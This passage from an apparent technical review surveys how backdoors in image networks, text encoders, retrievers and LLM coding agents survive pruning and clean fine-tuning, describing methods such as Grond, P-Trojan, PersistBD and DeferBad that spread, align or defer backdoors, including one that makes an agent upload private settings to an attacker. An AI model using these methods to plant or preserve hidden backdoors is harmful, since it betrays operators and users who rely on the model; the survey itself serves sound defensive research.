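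Using 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the pruning method reduced the success rate to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth. Accuracy fell by 1.47 points on average. Against one attack, which blends a pattern into the whole picture, the method cut 233 neurons, about 5% of the network.

Cutting more neurons is not always safer. When Wu and Wang searched harder for damaging changes, taking ten optimisation steps instead of one, the number of neurons cut against that attack rose from 233 to 296, but the attack's success rate after pruning also rose, from 0.46% to 31.34%. So many neurons had become sensitive that the search no longer separated the backdoor neurons from the rest. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, so the defender would have had no warning that pruning had failed.

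Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, need no data at all. A trigger is a small change to the input with a large effect, so some neurons must amplify it. The Lipschitz constant measures this amplification. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in a neuron's output and the change in the input that caused it. The weights give an upper bound on it, which for neuron k in layer l is:

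$$\|w_k^{(l)}\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

Here w is the neuron's weights, and σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾) is the most that layer i can stretch any input. The product is the same for every neuron in a layer, so comparing neurons within a layer requires only their weights. Channel Lipschitz pruning removes each neuron whose value is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average, with u set to 3 on CIFAR-10.

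The pruning took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor and reduced the average success of seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81%, while accuracy fell by 0.67 points. Values of u from 3 to 4 worked on most of the networks that Zheng and colleagues tried, but VGG-16 worked best with a value of about 9, which did not work on the others.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, first train the network to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is close to guessing. This mostly damages the neurons that serve the ordinary task and spares those of the backdoor, so the damaged network tends to assign every image to the attacker's class. They then try to restore its accuracy, but only by scaling whole filters, each of which is the set of weights that produces one channel. Adjusting every weight would undo the damage without revealing which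 neurons serve the backdoor. Filters whose scale drops close to zero are the suspects, and the defender removes them from the original network. In one case, removing 41 neurons cut the success rate of BadNets, an early attack that uses a small fixed patch as its trigger, from 100% to 0.20%.

### Measuring a neuron's response to the trigger

All four signs are indirect. Zheng and colleagues also defined a direct measure, trigger-activated change, to check whether their method was cutting the right neurons:

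$$\mathrm{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big\|F_k(x) - F_k(x')\big\|_2$$

D is a set of clean inputs, F_k(x) is the output of neuron k on input x, and x′ is x with the trigger added. In a ResNet-18 backdoored with BadNets, a few neurons had extremely high values, and most of these also had abnormally high Lipschitz bounds.

This measure requires triggered inputs, so only someone who knows the trigger can compute it, such as the attacker or a researcher who planted the backdoor as an experiment. A defender could instead use a trigger recovered by a scan, but the values would then describe the recovered trigger, which may work through different neurons from the attacker's.

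Pruning a few neurons removes less of a backdoor's effect when that effect is spread across many neurons. Suppose a trigger adds 10 units to the score of the attacker's passage, and this effect is the sum of contributions from neurons in a 512-neuron layer. If 5 neurons contribute 2 units each, cutting those 5 removes the whole effect. If 500 neurons contribute 0.02 units each, cutting 5 removes only 0.1 units, or 1%, and halving the effect takes 250 cuts, almost half the layer. A defender can cut that many without much harm to the ordinary task only if the task hardly uses those neurons, as was true of the idle ones that Liu and colleagues removed.

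In a retriever, the attacker may not need all 10 units. If 6 are enough to lift the planted passage into the top results, the concentrated backdoor fails after 3 cuts, while the spread-out one survives 200.

Spreading the effect also hides the neurons from a rule that looks for outliers. If m of n neurons respond equally to the trigger and the others not at all, simple algebra puts each responding neuron this many standard deviations above the layer's average:

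$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m}}$$

With 5 of 512 neurons, the result is about 10, far above a threshold of 3. With 500 of 512, it is about 0.15. The result falls below 3 once m exceeds a tenth of n, so a backdoor spread over 52 neurons would pass. This holds even if the defender can measure trigger-activated change directly, and a real defender has to work from weaker signs. However, someone who knew which 52 neurons to cut could still remove the backdoor with fairly little harm to the model. To survive such pruning, the attacker has to spread the backdoor further or put it on neurons the model cannot do without.

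### Backdoors on neurons the model needs

Liu and colleagues built an attack in which the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task. They trained a clean network, removed its idle neurons and continued training on poisoned data, so the backdoor had to use the neurons that do normal work. Then they put the idle neurons back, with lower biases so they stayed inactive. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes these decoys first. The backdoor was still concentrated, because it and the ordinary task together used only 3% to 15% of the layer's neurons in the speech and sign models.

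In the face model, pruning did not stop this backdoor until clean accuracy was below 23%. In the speech model, reducing attack success to the earlier 13% lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a similar result for a traffic-sign network trained to evade pruning. The network's clean accuracy dropped below 40% before the backdoor disappeared.

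Fine-tuning on clean data mainly changes neurons that are active on that data, so it can overwrite a backdoor on shared neurons but may leave one on idle neurons untouched. Fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, cut the pruning-aware attack's success rate to 0% for faces and speech and to 37% for signs. It seemed to counter backdoors on either kind of neuron, although Liu and colleagues warned that they could not rule out a backdoor that survives both steps.

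Some backdoors may share neurons with the processing of clean examples even if the attacker didn't plan it. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested pruning on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The attack was clean-label, meaning the attacker adds triggers to training examples but leaves their labels correct. In three settings, pruning that lowered clean accuracy by up to 4 points had no effect on attack success. In the other settings, the largest drop in attack success was 28 points, with a standard error of 27. The paper attributes these results to the network learning the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean examples.

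This could matter for retrievers, because the grammar-error attack by Long and colleagues also paired each question with a correct passage. But clean labels do not reliably protect a backdoor. On ordinary image networks, Zheng and colleagues cut the success rate of a clean-label attack from 100% to 2.84%.

### Training against a pruning rule

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published attacks against 17 defences on image classifiers. Nine of the defences repair the weights, four by pruning and five by fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, each attack failed against at least one of these nine, meaning its success rate fell below 60%. Many of the attacks hide their triggers in the picture or their traces in the embeddings, but this did not protect them from repair.

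Xu, Liu and colleagues measured trigger-activated change, or how much a trigger changes a neuron's activation, in 512 neurons near the end of ResNet-18. A few neurons responded far more strongly than the rest. For ten of the attacks, pruning the neurons that responded most strongly removed the backdoor while accuracy stayed high. These backdoors therefore fit quite well with the assumption behind pruning, that a backdoor depends on a small number of neurons.

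The team then built Grond, an attack that breaks this assumption. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, optimised on a separate network to resemble features of the attacker's class. They add it to some training images of that class without changing the labels. After each pass through the training data, they apply the channel Lipschitz rule to their own model, replace the weights of any neuron above the threshold with the layer's average, and continue training. They tried setting the weights to zero, as a defender would, but training did not converge.

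Repeating these resets spreads the backdoor because training can make a trigger work in many different ways. Without resets, training tends to produce a few neurons with large weights. With them, a neuron that becomes prominent loses what it has learned at the end of the pass, while one below the threshold keeps it. Over 200 passes, the backdoor builds up from contributions each too small to cause a reset. The same reasoning applies to other pruning rules, because an attacker who controls training has the weights and plenty of clean data, and can compute any score that a defender can compute from these.

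The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 before and after pruning. WaNet slightly warps the image. Narcissus survived pruning best among the earlier attacks. The Grond model's trigger was in 5% of its training images.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Channel Lipschitz pruning | Reconstructive pruning | Average after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 71.71% | 1.06% | 49.02% | 13.82% | 33.90% |
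| WaNet | 99.37% | 4.60% | 0.49% | 2.12% | 3.17% | 2.59% |
| Narcissus | 99.64% | 96.54% | 49.18% | 97.82% | 94.59% | 84.53% |
| Grond | 98.04% | 99.73% | 94.01% | 87.89% | 85.22% | 91.71% |

Xu, Liu and colleagues trained Grond against only one of these rules, but it also resisted the other three. Fine-pruning includes a round of fine-tuning, so Grond also avoided the dilemma that Liu and colleagues had posed for attackers. Even someone who knew the trigger could not remove the backdoor by pruning the neurons with the highest trigger-activated change without also lowering clean accuracy.

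The BadNets row shows how much these results depend on the set-up. After channel Lipschitz pruning, BadNets succeeded 1% to 6% of the time in the tests by that method's developers and 49.02% of the time here, on the same type of network and the same image set. After fine-pruning, it succeeded 3% of the time in those earlier tests and 71.71% of the time here. A repair's published results therefore do not reliably predict how well it will work on another model, even against one of the simplest attacks.

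Fine-tuning did no better against Grond, whose attack success rate averaged 93.44% across the five fine-tuning methods. The strongest method, which limits unusually large weights as it retrains the model, left Grond with a success rate of 80.07%, compared with 2.84% for BadNets. Scanning did not reliably find Grond either, with Neural Cleanse flagging 5 of 20 Grond models.

Grond was less resistant on DenseNet-121, where the same fine-tuning method cut its success rate to 16.91%. Spreading may also not explain all of its resistance. On InceptionNeXt, the team trained a version with the same trigger but without the resets. After channel Lipschitz pruning, this version still succeeded 96.57% of the time and the full attack 96.87%, so the resets made almost no difference. They did help against the strongest fine-tuning method, which cut success to 2.37% without them but only to 92.02% with them.

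Part of Grond's strength probably comes from its trigger, which resembles patterns the network already detects. Adding the resets to older attacks helped five of them, including BadNets, survive adversarial neuron pruning much better, but three others, including WaNet, improved only a little.

### From image networks to text encoders

Text encoders such as BERT are transformers, which have no convolutional channels. Each of their attention layers is divided into parallel heads. The channel Lipschitz rule does not fit attention, so Xu, Liu and colleagues adapted it to build Grond into image transformers. They treated each head as a neuron and halved the weights of heads that amplified their input too much. These backdoors still succeeded at least 85% of the time under three fine-tuning methods, but the team did not test any pruning defence against them.

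Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, pruned attention heads in BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. An unusual sentence structure triggered one backdoor, and a biblical or poetic style triggered another. Both triggers are closer to the grammar errors used by Long and colleagues than to a patch on a picture. Chapagain's team tried six ways of choosing heads, such as cutting those whose weights mattered least to the loss on clean data. They usually stopped pruning when accuracy fell below 85%, then fine-tuned the remaining model. The table gives the label flip rate, the share of negative reviews that the trigger made the model label positive.

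| Repair | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.73% | 35.37% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| Best of the six pruning strategies | 31.71% | 28.11% |

Pruning kept accuracy at about 92%, but it barely improved on fine-tuning with a higher learning rate, and the differences are well within the variation between runs. The best pruning strategy also depended on the trigger, so a defender who does not know the trigger would not know which to choose. The strategy that did best on style triggers left a flip rate of 35.54% on sentence-structure triggers, worse than the higher learning rate alone. The flip rates somewhat overstate how much of the backdoors remains, since even a clean classifier misreads some negative reviews. Still, no strategy came close to the low rates that pruning often achieves on image networks.

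Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, measured how much ability larger language models can lose to pruning. They built about 800 backdoored models that generate text and tested five kinds of pruning. They expected backdoors to occupy a smaller part of a model than general knowledge does, so that pruning would remove the backdoors first. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25 and the unpruned models scored about 0.58.

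The expectation held for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads cut average attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers, the other main component of a transformer, cut it to 7%. MMLU scores fell to between 0.43 and 0.45. The models' margin over guessing on MMLU was a little under 60% of its original size, while attack success was a third to a half of its original rate. Removing individual weights throughout the model instead cut attack success to about 2%, but MMLU fell to 0.30, not far above guessing.

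For backdoors that turn the tone of an answer negative, however, pruning did not remove the backdoor before it damaged the model's knowledge. Removing half of the heads or feed-forward layers reduced attack success from 46% to about 26% and MMLU to about 0.44, so the backdoor and the knowledge declined at almost the same rate. With 90% removed, MMLU fell to the guessing level, while attack success rose to between 61% and 81%. Some of this rise may come from how the judging model rates the output of a badly damaged model. None of these backdoors was trained to resist pruning.

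Other results on language models are more limited. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a backdoor in pre-trained models that kept a 99.2% success rate after fine-pruning removed 10% of the neurons. This was a mild test, since the image and speech backdoors of Liu and colleagues failed only after pruning removed more than two thirds of a layer's neurons.

*SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that its backdoor in pre-trained text encoders also resists fine-pruning. The design is fairly similar to that of a retriever backdoor. Contrastive training pulls texts with the same sentence structure together in the embedding space and pushes those with different structures apart, while a frozen copy of the encoder keeps clean embeddings in place.

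*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) places a backdoor for AI agents in neurons that are dormant on benign data, the kind that fine-pruning targets. The paper notes that this makes the neurons candidates for pruning but does not establish that any particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

No published work appears to test any of the four neuron-pruning methods on a dense retriever. The closest test is by Xu, Hua and Xiao, who tried to repair a retriever by removing its smallest weights and failed. They chose weights by size rather than targeting suspect neurons, so their result is little evidence about the four methods.

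Three of these pruning methods could carry over to retrievers with modest changes. Fine-pruning needs only activations on ordinary queries and a benchmark to decide when to stop. Adversarial and reconstructive pruning need a loss on clean data, which could be the contrastive loss used to train retrievers. But backdoor neurons may not stand out as clearly in a retriever as in a classifier. Disturbing a classifier's weights can reveal the attacker's class because that class is always one of the possible outputs, whereas a retriever's clean data may not contain the planted passages.

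Pruning also changes the embeddings, so an operator would normally have to encode the whole collection again. If the retriever has separate encoders, as DPR does, the operator could prune only the question encoder, since the trigger arrives in the query. The existing index could then be kept, provided that the two encoders still match well enough on ordinary questions. A benchmark can measure that match, but not whether the trigger still works or whether a backdoor that seems to be gone will return after slight retraining.

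## Fine-tuning on clean data

Many teams that download a retriever train it further on their own questions and passages, whether or not they suspect a backdoor. This sometimes removes a backdoor, but in other cases the backdoor survives almost untouched. An attacker can even build one that starts to work only after the user has adapted the model.

### Why a backdoor might or might not fade

A network that learns a new task tends to get worse at earlier ones, because training changes weights that the earlier tasks relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can also weaken a backdoor. But clean data normally contain no triggers, so the training loss does not depend on whether the trigger still works, and any damage to the backdoor is a side effect.

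Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, worked out when to expect this damage. Let L_bd be a loss that is low when the trigger works, and G_bd its gradient, the direction of weight change that raises it fastest. G_cl is the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean data. One step of clean training moves the weights against G_cl, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η, and the backdoor loss changes roughly like this:

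$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}$$

Here θ is the weights before the step and θ′ is the weights after it. If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their inner product is negative, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are perpendicular, the step does not affect the backdoor. If they point in partly the same direction, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The approximation holds only for a small step, and both gradients change as training continues.

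In experiments on image classifiers, fine-tuning removed some backdoors and left others intact. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tests fine-tuning a network for German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly, and a handcrafted one disappeared after a single epoch (one pass through the data). A backdoor built into the network's structure remained, because fine-tuning changes only weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor in the weights. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training set cut its success rate from 60.8% to 21.9% in one traffic-sign network, but the rate stayed at 99% or more through all 20 epochs in two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Grond, the attack trained against pruning, also survived most fine-tuning.

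Triggers for retrievers can be ordinary features of text, such as grammar errors or a word like "author". A team's own queries will include some of these, paired with correct passages, but fine-tuning on them may still not remove the backdoor. A backdoor triggered by "author" survived when Xu, Hua and Xiao tried to repair the model with 27,500 clean pairs. About 220 of those pairs contained the word, if it was as common there as it is in TriviaQA.

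Three kinds of backdoor are easy to confuse. A persistent backdoor works in the downloaded model and still works after fine-tuning. A dormant backdoor does nothing in the downloaded model, even when the trigger is present, and becomes active once the user adapts the model. A returning backdoor works at first, seems to vanish during fine-tuning, and comes back with later training. Even a tester who knew the trigger would miss a dormant backdoor before the model was adapted, and would miss a returning one if they tested after it seemed to vanish and before it came back.

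### Triggers that ordinary data keep alive

If backdoors fade because the user's data contain nothing like the trigger, an attacker can choose a trigger that resembles something in the data. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in TransTroj, an attack on image encoders. Suppose the trigger gives any picture an embedding like that of a dog. If the user's task includes dogs, every ordinary dog picture in the training data helps preserve the part of the embedding space that the backdoor uses.

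Wang and colleagues define two conditions. F is the clean encoder, F̃ the backdoored one, x ⊕ t an image with the trigger, x_t an ordinary image of the target class, and d a measure of similarity such as the cosine:

$$\text{pre-indistinguishability:}\quad d\big(F(x \oplus t),\,F(x_t)\big) > \epsilon_1$$

$$\text{post-indistinguishability:}\quad d\big(\tilde F(x \oplus t),\,\tilde F(x_t)\big) > \epsilon_2$$

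The pre-attack condition depends only on the trigger, since it must hold in an untampered encoder. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning therefore doesn't change it. This is too strong, because fine-tuning also moves a clean encoder's embeddings, but the trigger's resemblance to a real class plausibly lasts longer than an arbitrary link.

To meet the first condition, the attacker downloads ten pictures of the target class and averages their embeddings, then optimises a faint pattern over the whole image until pictures with the pattern embed close to that average. The pattern changes no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. To meet the second, the attacker trains the encoder on 50,000 unlabelled images to bring the embeddings of pictures with the pattern even closer to the average, while keeping clean embeddings where they were. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's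 data but has to guess a class that will occur in it.

The team attacked four pretrained models (ResNet, VGG, ViT and CLIP's image encoder) and used six classification tasks, including traffic signs, pet breeds and everyday objects. The table compares TransTroj with two older attacks on three of the models, showing the range of attack success rates over the six tasks after 20 epochs of fine-tuning the whole network. NeuBA ties its triggers to output vectors that the attacker chooses in advance, without reference to any real class.

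| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 1.04% to 81.28% | 3.81% to 75.14% | 0.06% to 0.41% |
| NeuBA | 2.92% to 13.74% | 48.69% to 63.88% | 56.30% to 81.95% |
| TransTroj | 98.68% to 100% | 91.47% to 100% | 99.36% to 100% |

BadEncoder works well when the user freezes the encoder and trains only a classifier, so its low rates here show how much full fine-tuning can weaken an ordinary backdoor. TransTroj's success rate hardly changed during training. In its least successful ResNet-18 case, the rate fell from 99.71% after the first epoch to 98.68% after the twentieth. NeuBA's rate fell from 97.33% to 46.32% on one task within ten epochs.

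This comparison doesn't separate the trigger's effect from that of the altered weights. A pattern optimised to look like a dog to a clean encoder might fool a clean downstream classifier fairly often too. Wang and colleagues found that resetting the last few layers to random values before fine-tuning weakened the attack. In one test on pet breeds, attack success fell from 99.73% to 32.92%, but accuracy also fell, from 88.33% to 79.49%.

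Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, used a trigger that already occurs in clean data. They studied what happens when a user copies a suspect model by distillation on clean images. With four conventional triggers, attack success was above 96% in the original ImageNet classifiers and below 1% in the copies. Their attack, DAR, searches clean images for a pattern that many of them share, such as a similar small patch in the bottom right-hand corner. The attacker relabels only those images, 3% to 5% of the total, and later pastes the pattern onto any image to activate the backdoor. With DAR, attack success in the copies was between 94.83% and 98.96%.

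Some of the clean images that the user fed to the suspect model contained the pattern, and the copy learned the attacker's answer for them. When Lee and colleagues left the target class out of the images, attack success fell to zero. DAR also lowered the original model's accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points. Fine-tuning on correct labels is safer than distillation in this respect, because the model trains on the right answers instead of the attacker's. But a team loses that advantage if it lets a suspect retriever choose the "correct" passages for its training pairs.

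### Aligning a backdoor with the user's training

An attacker can also work on the gradients directly. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with P-Trojan, an attack on generative language models. P-Trojan searches for trigger tokens whose backdoor gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of an ordinary task, in this case judging whether a film review is positive. It compares gradients at the output of the last layer because the full gradient has one entry for every model weight.

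Clean training lowered attack success from 100% to 70% for a trigger of rare tokens, where the cosine between the two gradients was 0.20. Attack success stayed at 100% for an optimised trigger, where the cosine was 0.60. The rare-token backdoor weakened even though its cosine was positive, so alignment at the start of training only roughly predicts how well a backdoor survives.

Cui and colleagues also derive a limit on the backdoor loss after a weight change of size Δ, provided that the clean loss does not rise:

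$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta+\delta\theta) \le L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G \cos(G_{\text{bd}}, G_{\text{cl}})$$

The symbols β, υ and G are positive constants. The team concludes that perfectly aligned gradients prevent the backdoor loss from rising. But with a cosine of 1, the formula guarantees this only if Δ is at most 2υG/β, so the guarantee covers small updates but not necessarily a long round of fine-tuning.

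The experiments used three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, backdoored to reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" to triggered inputs. The table gives attack success at release and after fine-tuning on film reviews without triggers. The loss-optimised attack chooses trigger tokens that are easy to learn but ignores alignment, and BadEdit edits weights directly.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
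|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
| Loss-optimised tokens | 100% → 91% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 77% |
| BadEdit | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

P-Trojan still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time after a further round of fine-tuning on programming and mathematics problems. That round also included some clean film reviews, a common way to stop a model forgetting an earlier task. Without them, P-Trojan's success on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on reviews fell to 81%. Freezing part of the network instead of adding reviews kept accuracy at 95% and attack success at 100%. A user who tries to preserve the model's existing skills may therefore also preserve the backdoor, at least when the attacker has tied it to one of those skills. For a downloaded retriever, the main skill to preserve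 would be retrieval.

In the two larger models, BadEdit worked on little more than half of triggered inputs at best, but fine-tuning on clean data did not weaken it. Dai and colleagues also edited weights directly, though by a different method, so their changes to a retriever might also survive fine-tuning. P-Trojan would be harder to transfer to a retriever. Its trigger is a string of 3 to 15 optimised tokens that a user is unlikely to type by chance, and an attacker who needs a natural trigger has less freedom to improve the alignment.

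### Software agents trained in two stages

Zhan and colleagues tracked backdoors through a longer training process. They worked with agents that read, edit and run code, built on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a comment in code, and it made the agent upload a file of private settings to the attacker. A developer unaware of the backdoor first fine-tuned each model on records of solved tasks, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that earn the most reward.

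Every backdoor worked in 100% of tests at release. The table shows the success rate after each stage for an ordinary backdoor and for one strengthened with PersistBD, the team's method.

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | PersistBD, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
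| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all the damage, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of one or two points mean little.

PersistBD briefly trains an already backdoored model further before release, to better align the clean gradient with the backdoor gradient and to strengthen the backdoor. In the ordinary backdoors, the clean gradient's component along the backdoor gradient was between −0.079 and −0.135, so clean training tended to weaken them. PersistBD made this component slightly positive in all three models. Backdoor strength is measured as the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss. In the 7-billion model it rose from 10.9 to 14.3, which means the loss became about 30 times smaller. An ordinary test would not show the difference, because both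 versions succeed every time at release, but fine-tuning has to raise the loss further before the stronger one fails. Among models with a gradient component close to zero, those with the weakest backdoors kept 23% attack success after fine-tuning and those with the strongest kept up to 95%.

The backdoors had side effects that a careful buyer might notice. The strengthened 7-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command on 5% of clean inputs at release. Planting the original backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model cut the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a loss that would be obvious to anyone who compared the model with the official release.

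### Backdoors that wait for the user

Shin and Park (2024) noticed in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* that a model trained first to respond to a trigger and then to ignore it often regains part of the backdoor when someone fine-tunes it on clean data. They built DeferBad to exploit this. The attacker plants a backdoor in an image classifier, then retrains only some of its layers so that it labels triggered images correctly. The other layers still carry the backdoor, and the retrained ones cancel its effect. The user's fine-tuning disrupts this cancellation, and the backdoor becomes active without further action by the attacker.

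The attacker chooses which layers to update based on whether the network has batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations using averages from the training data). If it doesn't, the attacker updates the last few layers, which are also the ones users most often fine-tune. In networks with batch normalisation, the attacker updates the first few layers and holds the averages fixed, so the backdoor re-emerges when fine-tuning shifts those averages. BERT has no batch normalisation, so updating the last layers would be the natural choice to try on a text encoder.

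Shin and Park tested three image networks and report that fine-tuning activated the backdoor whether the user updated a few layers or all of them. They also report that it evaded seven defences, including Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning. The backdoor has no working trigger for a scanner to recover before fine-tuning, so scanning the downloaded file cannot show whether the adapted model is safe.

The backdoor in *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes effect after a different kind of adaptation, visual prompt learning. The user leaves an image model's weights unchanged and trains a prompt, a border of pixels that goes around every input picture and adapts the model to a new task. The attacker alternates between training a prompt as the user would and training the model to misclassify triggered pictures that carry the prompt. With a new prompt trained on separate data, the attack on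 a ResNet-50 succeeded for 98.66% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 12.44% for a clean model. Without a prompt, the trigger had no more effect on the backdoored model than on a clean one.

Yang and colleagues tried six defences on six models prepared for CIFAR-10. The models covered three networks, and each network had one attack that aims at a particular class and one that causes any error.

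| Defence | Models tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (trigger inversion) | All six | Missed all six, with scores of 1.03 to 1.45 against a threshold of 2 |
| ABS (stimulates neurons, then searches for a trigger) | All six | Missed all six |
| MNTD (classifiers trained to recognise backdoored models) | All six | Flagged both BiT models, mostly missed the four ResNet models |
| NAD (fine-tuning and distillation) | All six | Did not remove the attack; success on ResNet-50 was 99.10% |
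| Channel Lipschitz pruning | One ResNet-18 | Removed the attack; accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR (another repair method) | One ResNet-18 | Did not remove the attack; accuracy fell to 13.94% |

The paper counts pruning as a failure because it lowered accuracy. But a clean ResNet-18 with a prompt reached only 54.10% on this task. The backdoored model did better because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures, so most of what pruning removed was the extra accuracy from that training. The paper's explanation for the scanners' failures, dormancy, also fits poorly because the team ran the scanners on models with the prompt already in place.

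BadBone's results show a backdoor surviving changes to the weights only under NAD. They apply most directly to teams that freeze a downloaded encoder and train only a small addition to it. The attacker also needs a good guess at the user's task. When the attacker used pictures of faces to prepare the attack and the user's task was CIFAR-10, attack success was 79.26% but accuracy was 11.50%, close to guessing among ten classes, so the user would have discarded the model.

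*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* describes another kind of delay, which does not depend on fine-tuning. The attacker adds a small piece of code to a BERT classifier that counts triggered inputs. In the main tests, the backdoor had almost no effect until the count reached 500, then succeeded on 98.7% to 100% of triggered inputs. Because the counter is in the program rather than the weights, further training does not necessarily remove it. An operator can exclude it by loading only the weights into a trusted implementation of the network.

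### Backdoors that fade and return

The evidence for an unplanned return is weaker. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, an ordinary backdoor was at 6% after fine-tuning and rose to 12% after reinforcement learning. In another, a strengthened backdoor rose from 34% to 42%. Each test had only 100 cases, so chance could explain either rise, and the team leaves open whether they would recur.

The results of Cui and colleagues include a clearer case, although they do not discuss it as one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the success rate of the backdoor with loss-optimised tokens fell from 100% to 4% during clean-up on film reviews, then rose to 17% after training on programming and mathematics. In LLaMA3.2-1B, the programming and mathematics training lowered the rate further, so the effect is not general. Still, a low success rate right after fine-tuning does not show that a backdoor is permanently gone,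 and an attacker may also be able to revive one deliberately.

### When clean data help to create a backdoor

Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger when the poison is in the training set. For example, in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took a network already trained to recognise handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

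In the first training set, every image of 0 to 4 had both the patch and the wrong label, so the network could fit the data by learning to label those shapes as 7. The clean images ruled this out and left the patch as the only explanation. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits did not have this effect, and the figure fell to 6.2%.

The same thing happened in language models. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the outputs of another copy of itself even when the content seems unrelated. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German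 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training on Michael's lists alone for the same number of steps did not produce the effect.

A simple regression model accounts for this pattern. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training is biased against linking the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. This matches the experiments, in which using general instruction data instead of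 the clean number lists produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues trained on poisoned and clean examples together, rather than starting from a model that already had a backdoor. Their experiments therefore do not show that clean fine-tuning would strengthen a weak backdoor already in a retriever's weights. The finding matters to a team that buys or scrapes some of its training pairs. A trial run on the outside pairs alone could look harmless, and mixing them with the team's own pairs, which have the same format, could then bring out the backdoor. The results come from two language models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and a small digit classifier.

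Long and colleagues saw a similar effect in retrievers, where clean negatives strengthened their grammar-error backdoor.

### Fine-tuning a retriever on one's own pairs

The contrastive loss helps to explain why correct pairs may do little against a retriever's backdoor, even when some of the queries contain the trigger. The loss depends only on the scores of the passages in the training example. For a negative passage with score s_j, the slope of the loss is that passage's share of the total:

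$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Here s⁺ is the score of the correct passage, and the sum runs over the negatives. Training pushes a passage away from the query in proportion to this share. A planted passage that is not among the negatives has no share, so training does not directly push it away.

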